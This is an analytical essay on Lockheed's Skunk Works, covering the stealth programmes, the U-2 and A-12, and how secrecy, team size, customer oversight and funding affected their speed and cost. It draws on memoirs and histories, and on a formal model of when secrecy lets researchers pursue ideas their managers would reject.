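Rich called Ufimtsev's work "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough" for stealth, but his memory of the details is unreliable. He describes a forty-page paper that the Air Force had only recently translated. Richelson reports that the translation dates from 1971 and runs to more than 200 pages. Rich also says that the stealth story began with a briefing in July 1975, although he had seen the diamond two months earlier.

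Other accounts vary in how much they credit Ufimtsev. The 1992 Air & Space Forces Magazine article refers only to "well-established mathematical formulas," and Lockheed Martin's *Missions Impossible* (2016) mentions "obscure research" without naming anyone. Lockheed Martin's 2026 tribute, *Denys Overholser*, traces Echo 1 to a translated Soviet physics paper. Westwick writes that both American teams used the theory but that Northrop's especially recognised it as a major breakthrough.

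Northrop lost the contest even though it also had Ufimtsev's theory and had been building up its own group of radar theorists since the early 1960s. Westwick attributes Lockheed's advantage to management. Lockheed put its radar experts in charge of the design, while Northrop gave its aerodynamicists more say and ended up with a compromise. Ufimtsev's theory helped both companies predict a shape's radar echo, but they still had to decide how much flying performance to give up for a smaller one.

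### Why Lockheed nearly missed the contest

DARPA had not invited Lockheed to take part because, according to the agency's short history, *Stealth*, it did not know about Lockheed's work on the A-12 and SR-71, which had included reducing their radar echoes. Lockheed had done the work for the CIA and could not mention it in a sales pitch. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Lockheed could bid only after Johnson obtained a CIA letter permitting the company to disclose limited details.

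The story is credible because both the agency that ran the contest and the company it overlooked tell it. But secrecy may not have been the only cause. Rich and Janos add that the Pentagon passed over Lockheed partly because it had not built a fighter since the Korean War.

Lockheed learned about the contest when a friend in the Air Force's Tactical Air Command told Warren Gilmour, the Skunk Works' expert on Soviet weapons, that other companies were getting money to design a stealthy aircraft. Johnson then went to the CIA, which promptly released its radar test results. George Heilmeier, the director of DARPA, had given out all the money by the time Rich sent him the results.

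Accounts differ on the terms of Lockheed's entry. Rich was proud of having refused a $1 contract, because accepting it would have given the government the rights to Lockheed's equations and shapes. DARPA says Lockheed joined on a $1 contract, and so does *The Advent of Stealth*, a history by Pioneers of Stealth, an association of people from the programmes. Rich is probably wrong, since DARPA was the other party to the deal. Either way, Lockheed had to pay for its own study, which Rich expected to cost close to a million dollars.

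The lost time is harder to measure. DARPA had narrowed its original five companies to two by January 1975. According to Pioneers of Stealth, Lockheed met the radar target that spring and Northrop met it two months later, so the late start did not stop Lockheed from winning. But secrecy had nearly kept Lockheed out of the contest, and it got in only because an officer talked about something he perhaps should have kept to himself. If he had kept quiet, the United States would probably still have developed stealth aircraft, since Northrop also met the target, but it would have started with a design that did worse in the tests.

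Hiding the A-12's radar results from the Soviet Union made obvious sense. The harm here came from the CIA also hiding them from DARPA, another American agency, which was looking for exactly this experience.

### Have Blue

DARPA chose between Lockheed and Northrop by putting large models, up to full size, on a pole at a radar range in New Mexico, without asking whether either design could fly. Northrop's did better from the front, but Lockheed's was better overall. Lockheed won the right to build two prototypes under the code name Have Blue. The government put in $20 million, and Rich persuaded Lockheed's board to add $10 million while the company was recovering from huge losses on an airliner.

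The faceted shape was unstable in every direction. A pilot could fly it only because computers adjusted the control surfaces many times a second, a system called fly-by-wire. NASA and the Air Force had supported fly-by-wire research for more than a decade. The first Have Blue test aircraft flew in late 1977, 20 months after the contract. Westwick notes that neither prototype could fly in cloud, because Lockheed had not fitted heaters to keep ice off the air-pressure sensors.

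Rich and Janos describe a test in which Marines tried to track Have Blue with the radar of a Hawk missile battery. Rich had given them its flight plan. To protect the real secret, Lockheed let them believe that a black box in the nose was jamming their radar, though no such box existed. The aircraft passed directly overhead, but the crew saw only the ordinary jet following miles behind it on their screen.

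Both prototypes eventually crashed, though stealth caused neither accident, according to Overholser's obituary in Air & Space Forces Magazine. By then, the 18-month test series had convinced the Air Force that a real aircraft could match the stealth of a model mounted on a pole.

### The F-117's dates and costs

The Air Force began planning a combat version before Have Blue had flown. According to Pioneers of Stealth, it paid for a six-month design study in April 1977 and a larger one in October. Lockheed received the contract to develop the F-117 on November 16, 1978. The aircraft first flew 31 months later, in 1981, and entered service in October 1983.

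Lockheed built 59 production aircraft at $42.6 million each, or about $2.5 billion in all. That price excludes development, whose cost rose by 53 percent over the life of the programme. When the Air Force revealed the F-117, it praised the aircraft as a model of fast, secret procurement. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it later told a Senate subcommittee that crashes of two test aircraft had delayed the programme by almost a year. It also listed worker shortages, inflation and security clearance delays among the programme's difficulties.

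Clearing each worker took several months, and the workforce grew from about 75 to a few thousand. People waiting for clearance worked in a shop called "the icebox," making parts that revealed nothing about the project. "It held us back," Rich said.

In the 1991 Gulf War the F-117s attacked heavily defended targets in Baghdad, and Iraq shot none of them down. Their accuracy is less certain. The Defense Department claimed that 80 percent of their bombs hit, a figure Westwick also gives. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the hit rate between 41 and 60 percent, according to Richelson.

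### A secret that leaked from the start

In Air & Space Magazine's *Secrets of the Skunk Works*, Stephen Justice, a Skunk Works director, gives the usual reason for keeping such aircraft secret. He says developing a countermeasure takes about a tenth of the time and resources that went into the original.

Westwick writes that the stealth programme started as Confidential, the lowest level of classification. In 1976, after Lockheed had written Echo 1 and tested the diamond, the Pentagon made it a special access program, open only to a restricted list of people. The Skunk Works kept its own secrets throughout, but the government imposed its heaviest restrictions after Lockheed had shown that the main idea worked, when most of the remaining work was engineering.

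The Soviets knew that the Americans were working on stealth by 1975, because they read *Aviation Week*. Defense Secretary Harold Brown publicly confirmed the work in 1980. The Pentagon kept the F-117 itself secret until November 1988, five years after it entered service, and did not tell even Britain until late 1985. Pioneers of Stealth recall that the original aim was to protect the technology for three to five years.

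Some of this secrecy hindered the government itself. In 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was so reluctant to reveal the F-117 that the Air Force left it out of the raid on Libya. A year earlier, American intelligence agencies wrote a secret estimate of how the Soviets might respond to stealth. Richelson found that its Top Secret diagram of a stealth aircraft came from *Aviation Week*, whose artist had guessed wrong. He suggests that the Air Force may have withheld its data from the analysts.

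### Reading without publishing

Overholser could read Ufimtsev's work without revealing Echo 1 to Moscow. A closed team can use the open literature without adding to it. Westwick describes American policy as an attempt to install a "one-way valve" on technical information, and the Air Force paid translators to keep Soviet research coming in.

Critics of secrecy can argue from this that secret projects succeed only because other people publish. The history of the F-117 gives a good deal of support to that argument, and not only because of Ufimtsev. American researchers, some of them at universities in Michigan and Ohio, had worked on the theory of radar scattering for decades, and much of their work was unclassified. The early research on fly-by-wire was unclassified too. Ufimtsev, whose theory Overholser found in translation, had himself kept up with the American journals.

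Defenders of the Skunk Works can reply that the published theory was a small part of the job. The Soviets had the theory from 1962, yet a CIA assessment that Richelson quotes concluded that they had no stealth programme in the 1970s. Turning the theory into an aircraft took years of unpublished work. The F-117's four air-data probes stuck out of its nose, and designers could not coat the tips with radar-absorbing material, so they spent about three years finding another way to hide them. The openings for the infrared sensors needed a cover that would let infrared and laser light through but keep radar out. Engineers tried a special window, then replaced it with a fine steel mesh after a technician broke a $500,000 sheet of the window material. They also lined up the edges of the access panels with the edge of the wing, so that the wing's faint radar echo would hide theirs.

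The reply is right about where most of the effort went. It also explains why secrecy didn't cripple the project, since a team can test a sensor cover without Soviet help. But it doesn't show that the team could have done without the theory. Lockheed had reduced the A-12's echo by measuring models and changing them. It might have reached something like the F-117 that way, but it would have had to build and test many shapes that Echo 1 could rule out on a computer. Even Northrop, which had its own radar theorists, found Ufimtsev's work valuable.

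The F-117 shows that a closed team can do very well when people elsewhere publish, but not how the same team would do if everyone else were closed too. If both governments had classified their radar theory in the 1950s, Ufimtsev would have had fewer American papers to read, and Overholser would not have had Ufimtsev's work to use.

A supporter of secrecy might argue instead that the Soviet Union should never have let Ufimtsev publish, because his theory helped its main enemy get past air defences on which, by Rich's estimate, it had spent 300 billion roubles. The military case for keeping the theory secret is hard to dispute in hindsight. But secrecy would not have led to more inventions based on it, because the Soviet air force had shown no interest in using the theory and the Americans who did use it would never have seen it.

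## Who knew what inside and around the Skunk Works?

Overholser found the theory he needed for stealth in a published Soviet paper, but most of what a Skunk Works engineer had to know came from people in the same building. The group's success would be good evidence that compartmentalization does little harm if Johnson had stopped those people from talking to one another, but if he let them talk, it is evidence about keeping secrets from outsiders.

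### On the shop floor

For the U-2, Johnson put his engineers and draftsmen within 50 feet of the assembly line, according to Pedlow and Welzenbach. When the mechanics had trouble building something, the engineers gathered them around a drafting table, agreed on a change and pencilled it onto the drawing. They could usually fix a design fault within hours.

Rich's memoir, which *Managing Lockheed’s Skunk Works* quotes at length, describes the same habits on Have Blue two decades later. Designers spent at least a third of the day on the shop floor, and two or three shop workers were usually in the design room discussing a problem. Senior shop workers told designers bluntly when a drawing wouldn't work.

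About a dozen designers shared a rowdy room, Rich and Janos write, where a hydraulics specialist kept a home-made blowgun for firing clay pellets at the necks of colleagues who annoyed him. When the older engineers scoffed at the faceted stealth design, Rich made them take a crash course in the theory from Overholser. Under a strict need-to-know rule, a wing designer might have received only a list of permitted angles and been unable to question the reasoning behind them.

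These accounts are less independent than they look. Pedlow and Welzenbach cite an interview with Rich for the engineers' seating and the pencilled drawings, so both descriptions come largely from one man. Johnson agrees with Rich in his memoir, but he invented the system, and a machinist might have remembered it differently.

### Johnson's rules

Johnson wrote down 14 rules for running the group. FoAM's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works (aka. "Kelly's Rules")*, a copy of an older Lockheed web page, traces them to the XP-80 and dates their formal adoption to the early 1950s. Lockheed Martin still publishes the full list. Several rules deal with budgets, inspection and flight testing, but seven affect who knows what:

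- Rule 1 gives the manager practically complete control of the programme and has him report to a division president or someone higher.
- Rule 2 calls for small but strong project offices at both the company and the customer.
- Rule 3 says the number of people connected with the project must be "restricted in an almost vicious manner," to between 10 and 25 percent of the normal figure.
- Rule 4 asks for a very simple system of drawings that people can change easily.
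- Rule 5 keeps reports to a minimum, though the team must record important work thoroughly.
- Rule 12 requires mutual trust between the contractor and the military, with close contact every day.
- Rule 13 requires strict control over outsiders' access to the project and its staff.

Of the 14 rules, only Rule 13 is explicitly about security, and it concerns outsiders. None tells the manager to hide one part of the work from the people doing another. Doing so would make Rules 4 and 5 hard to follow, because people who can't walk over and ask a question need more answers in writing. In RAND's fictional AI company, Dr. Chen had to wait for a colleague to write her a sanitised document, whereas a U-2 mechanic could point at the part in question.

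The risk of a leak depends on how many people know something and how much each of them knows. Johnson's Rule 3 reduced the number of people, which gave some of the protection that other projects get by compartmentalizing information. His method left colleagues free to help each other, but a single spy in a small, well-informed team could have given away nearly the whole aircraft.

The arrangement also needed a cooperative customer. Johnson wrote that the CIA and Air Force together never had more than six representatives at the Skunk Works on the U-2 and SR-71 programmes. The Army had 145 staff involved in Lockheed's Cheyenne helicopter when it cancelled the project. Many more than six officials knew about the Skunk Works aircraft, but Johnson had to deal only with the representatives, and he could telephone one of them in the morning and have a decision before lunch. When Bissell gave Lockheed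 the A-12 in 1959, he agreed that the two sides would do business exactly as they had on the U-2. According to Johnson's log, which Robarge quotes, Bissell wanted nothing to do with the project otherwise.

### Counting the conversations

Secrecy within a team can block many exchanges of knowledge. A team of 25 people contains 300 possible pairs (25 × 24 ÷ 2), and if everyone is free to talk, every pair can share what they know.

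A group of 100 people has 4,950 possible pairs. If a security officer splits it into ten sealed groups of ten, each group has 45 pairs, so only 450 remain, about 9 percent of the original number. The organisation is four times the size of the small team, but each member can consult only nine colleagues instead of 24.

The sealed organisation may lose less than 91 percent of its useful conversations, because most pairs in any large workforce have little to say to each other about their work, and a sensible manager would put the people who need each other in the same group. But the manager has to know in advance who those people are. Few managers would have grouped the people welding the A-12's wing panels with someone who knew when Burbank chlorinated its water.

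Counting pairs can also understate a big improvement. If each of the ten groups has one coordinator, and the coordinators can all talk to one another, that adds only 45 pairs and raises the share from 9 to 10 percent. But a question from anyone can now reach anyone else through at most two coordinators. It may take longer and lose some detail on the way, and the coordinators have to recognise which questions matter.

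Size has a similar effect even without secrecy. Among 2,400 workers there are nearly 2.9 million possible pairs. If each worker can keep up with 24 colleagues, as in the small team, he is in touch with only 1 percent of the workforce, and most of the possible conversations don't happen.

### From 25 engineers to 8,000 workers

This matters because the Skunk Works did not stay small. The first four figures below come from Johnson's and Rich's memoirs, as cited in *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works*, and the rest come from Robarge.

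| Group | People |
|---|---|
| XP-80 engineers, 1943 | 23, including Johnson |
| U-2 engineers at the start, 1954 | 25, including Johnson |
| U-2 project staff, later | 81 |
| Design group for the A-12 and its successors | 75 |
| Machinists, mechanics and fabricators on the A-12 | About 2,400 |
| All workers at peak production, mid-1960s | Nearly 8,000 |
| Population of the A-12 test site by the end of testing | Over 1,800 |

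These figures count different things. The 8,000 workers were also building the A-12's variants, at about one aircraft a month, and some of the people at the test site may also appear in the other totals. Comparing the U-2's 81 with the A-12's 8,000 therefore exaggerates how much the Skunk Works grew. The design group for the A-12 and SR-71 was about as big as the U-2's whole staff, although the newer aircraft were far harder to design. Rich had a team of three for the engine inlets and joked that this was almost an empire by Skunk Works standards.

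The familiar picture of a few friends around a drafting table fits the designers but not the entire workforce of 8,000. The record is much stronger evidence for open conversation in a design office of 75 than throughout a secret factory. Neither memoir shows how freely a riveter on one side of the factory could ask about work on the other.

There were probably limits on what the factory workers knew. Dean's account of the U-2, in which people built a wing without knowing what the aircraft was for, is compatible with Rich's. A mechanic could know how to attach the wing, and notice that a bolt wouldn't fit, without knowing about flights over the Soviet Union. Withholding the mission would have harmed his work much less than withholding the design of the adjoining part.

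### Lockheed's managers and the CIA's analysts

The Skunk Works also kept secrets from the rest of Lockheed. In November 1954 an Air Force official, Trevor Gardner, warned Johnson that he might have to take leave from the company to build the U-2 if he did not "talk quietly". Lockheed was so busy that its executives had told Johnson not to commit to anything in Washington. Johnson used the warning to persuade them, and they approved the project two days later.

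The company's top managers knew they had a secret aircraft to build, but many people below them did not. Johnson took engineers off other Lockheed projects but could not tell their supervisors why. Years later he told Rich that most companies would never tolerate a group like theirs, because managers would hate being "kept in the dark because of security." He said some people at Lockheed resented it too.

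The Skunk Works kept its work from other Lockheed employees, so what its members saw as secrecy toward outsiders was also secrecy within the company. It would have excluded any engineer in the main plant who had already solved one of Johnson's problems. Johnson could get around this by recruiting the person he needed, but only if he knew whom to ask for.

The CIA similarly isolated the U-2 project within the agency. Allen Dulles, its director, put Bissell in charge of the project in 1954 but said it was too secret to explain, and handed him a packet of documents to read. Bissell then gave the project its own staff for contracts, money, supplies, communications and security, so that it did not have to ask the rest of the agency for help.

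The U-2 programme's tightest restrictions applied to its photographs. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, the most important part of the U-2's security was a new system of compartments for these photographs, which often limited how well the CIA's own analysts could use them. The compartments therefore affected the people interpreting the photographs more than the people designing the aircraft.

### What the suppliers knew

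Some suppliers knew a great deal. While Land's committee was studying the U-2 in the autumn of 1954, it invited Pratt & Whitney's chief engineer to discuss the engine, and Eastman Kodak's film expert and the president of the optical company Perkin-Elmer to discuss the camera. General James Doolittle, a Shell vice president who arranged for the company to develop the fuel, also sat on the government panel to which Land's committee belonged.

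These people could deal with Johnson directly. James Baker, the lens designer, flew to California in January 1955 to ask him for more room in the camera bay. Johnson replied, "Six more inches? I'd sell my grandmother for six more inches!" Baker then shortened the lens. On an aircraft this small, the camera and airframe teams had to know each other's limits, and keeping them apart would have slowed the bargaining.

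Other suppliers heard a cover story. When Johnson ordered altimeters that read up to 80,000 feet, the Kollman Instrument Company wanted to know why, since its instruments stopped at 45,000. CIA security officers briefed a few Kollman officials and invented an explanation about experimental rocket planes. Kollman could do its work with a false explanation because it needed to know the altitude but not the aircraft.

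Lockheed's competitors also learned some of its secrets. Lockheed had no radar range of its own in 1975, so it tested an early stealth model at a range owned by McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker. Rich and Janos write that the radar operator thought the model had fallen off its pole. He then detected a crow that had landed on the model, and Rich did not tell him that the signal came from the bird.

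In the later contest with Northrop, the companies tested their models on different days. But Lockheed's model was so hard to detect that the pole under it produced a stronger echo, and the companies had to share the cost of a new pole. Overholser designed the new pole, and Northrop's stealth engineer was in the control room for its test. Northrop's programme manager wondered aloud what Lockheed's model must be like if Lockheed could do that with a pole.

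### Congress, airmen and the public

Dulles told only four members of Congress about the U-2. He briefed two senators in February 1956, and on their advice he told two senior members of the House Appropriations Committee. The House Armed Services Committee got no CIA briefing until after the Soviets shot down Powers in 1960. Soviet radar had been tracking the flights since 1956, so for nearly four years Soviet officials knew more about them than most of the people who oversaw the American military.

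The Air Force was a partner in the U-2 and supplied about half of the government staff, but most of its officers knew nothing about the aircraft. Air bases across the country held sealed orders in case a U-2 had to make an emergency landing. In April 1956 a U-2's engine failed over the Mississippi, and the pilot decided he could glide to Albuquerque. The base commander there learned the contents of his sealed orders about half an hour before the plane arrived and military police surrounded it.

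People on the ground and in airliners reported the high, glinting aircraft as flying saucers. Air Force investigators could check the reports against the CIA's flight logs but could not tell the witnesses what they had seen. Pedlow and Welzenbach estimate that U-2 and A-12 flights accounted for more than half of all UFO reports in the late 1950s and most of the 1960s.

The A-12 was harder to conceal because it needed 86 miles to turn at full speed. The military arranged for its radar stations not to report very fast aircraft, but airline crews saw it. By early 1964 the editor of *Aviation Week* had hinted that he knew about secret work at the Skunk Works and would not let another publication get the story first. This was one reason the White House revealed part of the programme that February.

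In 1976 Rich could still discuss his results fairly freely with generals. He rolled ball bearings across their Pentagon desks and announced, "Here's your airplane!", meaning that the plane's radar echo was no bigger than a ball bearing's. A few months later he could do this only for people with clearance. Families knew the least. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Secrecy and Then Illness Work Against Engineer’s Public Bows*, Rich showed his family the Distinguished Service Medal he received in 1975 but could not tell them how he had earned it.

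### Hidden money

Secrecy made it easier to pay for the U-2. A 1949 law let the CIA's director spend federal money without vouchers, the usual records of government payments. No other federal employee had this power. Eisenhower let Dulles draw on a reserve fund for covert operations, and in February 1955 Bissell kept the work going by posting a cheque to Johnson's home. The formal contract followed on March 2.

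The CIA also gave Lockheed "performance specifications," which set out what the aircraft had to do, instead of the Air Force's more rigid technical ones. Johnson thought this would save a lot of money. But an agency working openly could use performance specifications too.

Buying materials in secret took more effort. The CIA's security office had to make sure nobody could trace a large number of contracts back to the agency. Johnson and Rich recalled that a CIA partner set up shell companies to buy Soviet titanium. When the Air Force wanted its own U-2s in 1956, it transferred the money to the CIA, which placed the order. For Have Blue, an Air Force major obtained six engines from the Navy and had them shipped through false addresses and drop boxes, according to bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, which condenses Rich's memoir.

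### The desert, the trucks and the bus

Testing in Nevada required moving people and aircraft in and out without attracting attention. From October 1955 a military transport plane took Lockheed's staff to the U-2 site on Monday mornings and brought them home on Fridays. On November 17 the plane crashed in the deadliest accident of the U-2 programme, killing all 14 people on board, including the project's security officer and four of his staff.

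Only part of the cost of the desert site was due to secrecy. The CIA wanted somewhere safe as well as hidden, and a dry lake bed is a good place to land an unfamiliar aircraft. Burbank's runway was too short for the A-12 in any case. But security was a large part of the reason for choosing such a remote place, and the A-12 needed much more than a runway there. Workers lived in trailers at first, and trucks brought in 500,000 gallons of fuel a month until the fuel tanks were ready in early 1962.

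Lockheed had flown the first U-2 to Nevada in the hold of a cargo plane. The A-12 was too big for that and too secret to fly there itself, so it went by road. On the night of February 26, 1962, a truck left Burbank with the fuselage in a crate 35 feet wide and 105 feet long. Highway patrolmen and CIA security officers escorted it on the two-day journey. Crews had to take down road signs, trim trees and level banks to let the crate through.

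Later that year an oncoming Greyhound bus scraped the crate carrying part of the second aircraft. Project managers quickly paid nearly $5,000 for the damage so that no insurer or court would ask what was inside.

### Cover stories and their price

Some cover stories took little effort and worked. When an A-12 crashed in May 1963, officials told the press it was an F-105, an ordinary fighter. The pilot, Ken Collins, was wearing a standard flight suit, which spared him some awkward questions. Crews recovered the wreckage in two days, and security officers had the witnesses sign secrecy agreements.

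Secrecy also created new work. The 1964 announcement said that the "A-11" aircraft were at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where there were none, so pilots had to rush two YF-12As there from the secret site. The aircraft arrived so hot that they set off the fire extinguishers in their hangar. The president had also promised to set an official speed record. The only test aircraft that had flown fast enough was one of the CIA's A-12s, and the agency refused to let it take part, partly because outsiders would notice how it differed from the YF-12A. The Air Force took more than a year to get a YF-12A ready.

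The U-2's cover story did the most damage. The CIA said the aircraft studied the weather, and it planned to keep saying so even if one came down in the Soviet Union and the pilot survived. In June 1956 Land and James Killian, another of Eisenhower's science advisers, suggested admitting the flights and saying they guarded against a surprise attack. Bissell's staff set the idea aside. Four years later the Soviets captured Powers alive, and Pedlow and Welzenbach call the decision to stick to the weather story disastrous. The harm was diplomatic and came long after Lockheed had finished its work, so it would not appear in any measure of how quickly or cheaply the Skunk Works built the plane.

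### The bill for security

Pedlow and Welzenbach write that keeping the U-2 and its successors secret was costly and time-consuming, but they don't give a total. According to bbnotes' summary, Rich thought the Air Force's special access rules raised the cost of Have Blue by 25 percent and nearly paralysed the work. If the $30 million budget included that increase, the rules accounted for about $6 million of it. The figure is only a rough guide, because Rich had reason to complain about rules the Air Force had imposed on him and had no identical project without them to compare.

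One of those rules required two people to be present whenever anyone handled a blueprint. This made blueprints harder to copy but did not stop either person from understanding them. Such a rule can slow a team down even if everyone on it is allowed to know everything.

The U-2 programme occasionally did without special security measures. Baker was designing lenses for the Air Force and the Smithsonian Institution at the same time as his secret ones for the CIA. Herbert Miller, the U-2 project's executive officer at the CIA, told him to do the U-2 work in the open and not to classify any of the documents, because he thought special security measures would attract attention and slow Baker down. Nobody noticed, and Baker used his computer program to finish the calculations for one very complex lens in 16 days.

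## Did secrecy help, or was it the small team, the freedom and the money?

James Baker designed lenses for the U-2 without any special security and still worked very quickly. The rest of the project was secret, but it also had excellent engineers, a strong manager, a committed customer, urgency, money and little routine oversight. Any of these could explain its speed, and a project can have most of them without being secret.

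### What came with the secrecy

Johnson's engineers were already good before they worked in secret. Secrecy made it a little easier to take them off other projects, but any company can staff a project this way if its top managers care enough about the work. The urgency came from German jets in 1943 and from fear of Soviet bombers in 1954, and it would have been just as great if the newspapers had known about the aircraft.

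Secrecy probably did more to limit the customer's demands. Some Air Force officials had wanted a second engine and an armoured cockpit, and officials who don't know an aircraft exists can't ask for either. An open agency can also give one person the final say and keep everyone else out, but this is harder to keep up because the people left out know about the project and can complain.

Secrecy also helped bring in the money, since a fund for covert operations paid for the U-2. Current US purchasing rules, which Joseph and Poznansky quote, let an agency skip open competition if revealing what it needs would harm national security. These arrangements save time at the start of a project. But governments can fund open projects quickly when they want to, and the CIA held a competition for the A-12 even though the project was secret.

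Projects that had only secrecy or only freedom would help separate the effects of the two. Have Blue comes close to having secrecy without freedom. It had a small team and a trusted manager, but the Air Force's special access rules took away some of the team's freedom. Rich's complaints about the cost and delay don't support the idea that more secrecy made the Skunk Works faster.

Two European companies come close to the second kind. In 1957, Ralph Hooper and a few colleagues at Hawker in Britain began designing the P.1127, a jet that could take off vertically by swivelling its engine nozzles. Hawker paid for the early work itself because the British government had no plans to buy such an aircraft. An American programme to help NATO allies paid for most of the engine's development, and NASA tested a flying model. The P.1127 first hovered in October 1960 and led to the Harrier. In France,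 Marcel Dassault's small design office tended to build a prototype quickly, fly it and develop it into the next one. It flew a small delta-winged jet in 1955 and the larger Mirage III in November 1956.

Both companies kept their drawings from competitors, but they didn't hide their aircraft behind cover stories or test them at a base that officially did not exist. Fighters and Mach 3 spy planes are so different that we can't use their schedules to judge how much secrecy sped up or slowed Johnson's work. But the two companies do show that a small team with a lot of freedom could produce an original aircraft without his level of secrecy.

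### Do small teams have more original ideas?

Johnson's rules required a small team, and there is some statistical evidence that small teams do more original work. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (*Nature*, 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products to see whether each one had replaced the work it built on or added to it.

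Their measure, the disruption index, depends on what later authors cite. For a scientific paper, it uses three counts:

- N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself.

The index is (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R) and runs from −1 to 1. If 50 later papers cite only the new paper (N_F), 20 cite both the new paper and its references (N_B), and 30 cite only the references (N_R), the score is (50 − 20) / 100, or 0.3. A high score suggests that people stopped looking at the older work once they had the new paper.

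*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reported that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. From one member to 50, it fell by 70 percent for papers, 50 percent for software and 30 percent for patents, which are probably the closest of the three to aircraft design. Part of the decline arose because small and large teams work on different subjects, but nearly two-thirds of it remained in comparisons of papers by the same author that controlled for content.

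Huang and Xie (2026) dispute the finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, arguing that it comes mostly from the way the index works. Larger teams cite more references, which makes it more likely that a later paper citing their work will also cite one of those references, and this lowers the score. When Huang and Xie deleted references at random until teams of all sizes had lists of similar length, larger teams came out as more disruptive. They also tried a new measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. On 47 million papers, the average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

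Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the new measure doesn't distinguish building on earlier work from replacing it. Their example is a 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter near absolute zero, from sodium atoms, just after another team had made one from rubidium. The original index gives the sodium paper −0.55, which fits a paper that built on earlier work. The new measure gives it +0.61, because it counts obscure references as much as the one the paper mainly extended. Among papers with equal numbers of references, they found that groups of authors were still more likely than single authors to write the 5 percent of papers that most strongly built on earlier work. This is a good answer to the complaint about reference lists, but it doesn't show that small teams make more breakthroughs.

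The dispute hardly matters for Lockheed, because the Skunk Works' teams would count as large by these standards. According to the news site The Conversation, the effect shows up even between one person and ten, and Johnson had 23 engineers on the XP-80 and 75 designers for the A-12 and its successors. In the 2017 version, small teams with grants from major government agencies were also no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues describe the people who do disrupt their fields as "bold" and "broke," but Lockheed had a $22.5 million CIA contract.

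A small team could still be faster. Johnson wanted few people so that they could talk and decide quickly, and citation counts don't measure speed.

### When it pays to hide an idea from the boss

Freedom from oversight is the advantage most closely tied to secrecy. Joseph and Poznansky's model of a researcher and a manager describes when secrecy lets an agency pursue ideas it would otherwise reject.

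The researcher has an idea. She can drop it, ask her manager to approve a pilot study, or run the pilot in secret. If she runs one, both of them see the result, and the manager decides whether to put the idea into use. An open agency works the same way, except that she can't run the pilot in secret.

Both people want what is good for the country, and both count the idea's full benefit. They also face political damage, such as blame for wasted money or a fatal accident. Whoever authorises a step suffers the full damage from it, and the other person suffers less, for working at the same place. The last column below gives an example with invented numbers.

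| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| π | The idea's true effect, which nobody knows beforehand | Unknown |
| m | The pilot's result, an imperfect sign of π | Unknown until the pilot |
| e₀ | The expected effect before any pilot | 0.5 |
| k | The cost of authorising the pilot | 1 |
| c | The cost of authorising deployment | 2 |
| x | The share of a cost that the bystander pays | 0.2 |
| λ | The chance that the pilot will convince the manager | 0.25 |
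| e₁ | The expected effect if it does convince him | 5 |
| θ | How much the pilot improves the idea | 0.5 |

The value of e₀ assumes that an unconvincing pilot would point to an effect of −1, since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.5. The researcher and the manager can have different costs, so the formulas mark the researcher's with R and the manager's with D, for "decider." In the example their costs are the same, so they have the same preferences.

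Secrecy makes the difference between trying the idea and abandoning it when three conditions hold.

1. **The manager won't deploy the idea untested.** This requires e₀ < c_D, and 0.5 is less than 2. The published article prints k_D here, apparently by mistake, since deployment costs c_D. The example passes either way.
2. **He won't approve an open pilot.** This requires λ(e₁ + θ − c_D) < k_D. A convincing pilot would be worth 5 + 0.5 − 2 = 3.5 to him. A one-in-four chance of that is worth 0.875, but the pilot costs him 1 whatever happens. He expects to lose 0.125, so he refuses.
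3. **The researcher will run the pilot in secret.** This requires λ(e₁ + θ − x·c_R) > k_R. She also pays 1 for the pilot. But if it works, the manager will authorise deployment, and she will pay only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 of that cost. Success is worth 5.1 to her, a one-in-four chance of it is worth 1.275, and she expects to gain 0.275.

They reach different decisions despite having identical preferences, because she can pass most of the deployment cost to him.

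The manager also gains from her secrecy. A pilot he didn't authorise reduces his gain by only 0.2, so he expects to gain 0.875 − 0.2 = 0.675. He is better off not looking into what she is doing, even if looking is free, because he would then have to stop the pilot and get nothing, or approve it and expect to lose 0.125.

In this example, secrecy changes the outcome only if the pilot's chance of success is between about 20 and 29 percent. Below that range the researcher drops the idea, and above it the manager approves the pilot openly. Joseph and Poznansky expect secrecy to matter most for two kinds of idea. The first is so uncertain that it could turn out very well or very badly, so a pilot could change the manager's mind. The second looks promising but needs research too controversial for him to approve.

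Secrecy creates no extra value here. If the manager did approve the pilot openly, he would lose 0.125 and the researcher would gain 1.075, a total of 0.95. In secret, he would gain 0.675 and she would gain 0.275, which also adds up to 0.95. Secrecy only moves most of the pilot's cost from him to her. An agency might achieve the same thing openly by giving researchers small budgets of their own and holding them, not their managers, responsible for failed pilots. But this might not work because, according to Joseph and Poznansky, the public expects managers in open agencies to know what their staff are doing, whereas secrecy gives managers an excuse.

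The basic model also assumes that the manager sees the pilot's real result. If only the researcher sees it, she may be tempted to exaggerate. In the example, the manager wants to deploy the idea if he expects an effect above 1.5, while she wants to deploy it if she expects anything above −0.1, because she will pay so little of the cost. For any result in between, she would like him to think the pilot went better than it did. This problem is separate from LeCun's worry that researchers in secretive organisations fool themselves.

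Joseph and Poznansky propose hiring "unscrupulous patriots," people who don't mind controversial research but care a great deal about the harm a bad project could do. For the researcher to agree with the manager about every result, her disutility from deployment would have to be c_D / x, which is 10 in the example, or five times his. An agency may not find many people who care that much.

### Does the U-2 fit the model?

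Joseph and Poznansky apply the model mainly to the CIA's mind-control experiments and its first spy satellite, but also to the U-2. They treat the Air Force as the open institution, where senior officers, and possibly Congress, would examine whatever it paid for. The Air Force chose Bell's and Martin's designs over Fairchild's and Lockheed's. General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, stood up halfway through Lockheed's briefing and said he wasn't interested in a plane with no wheels or guns.

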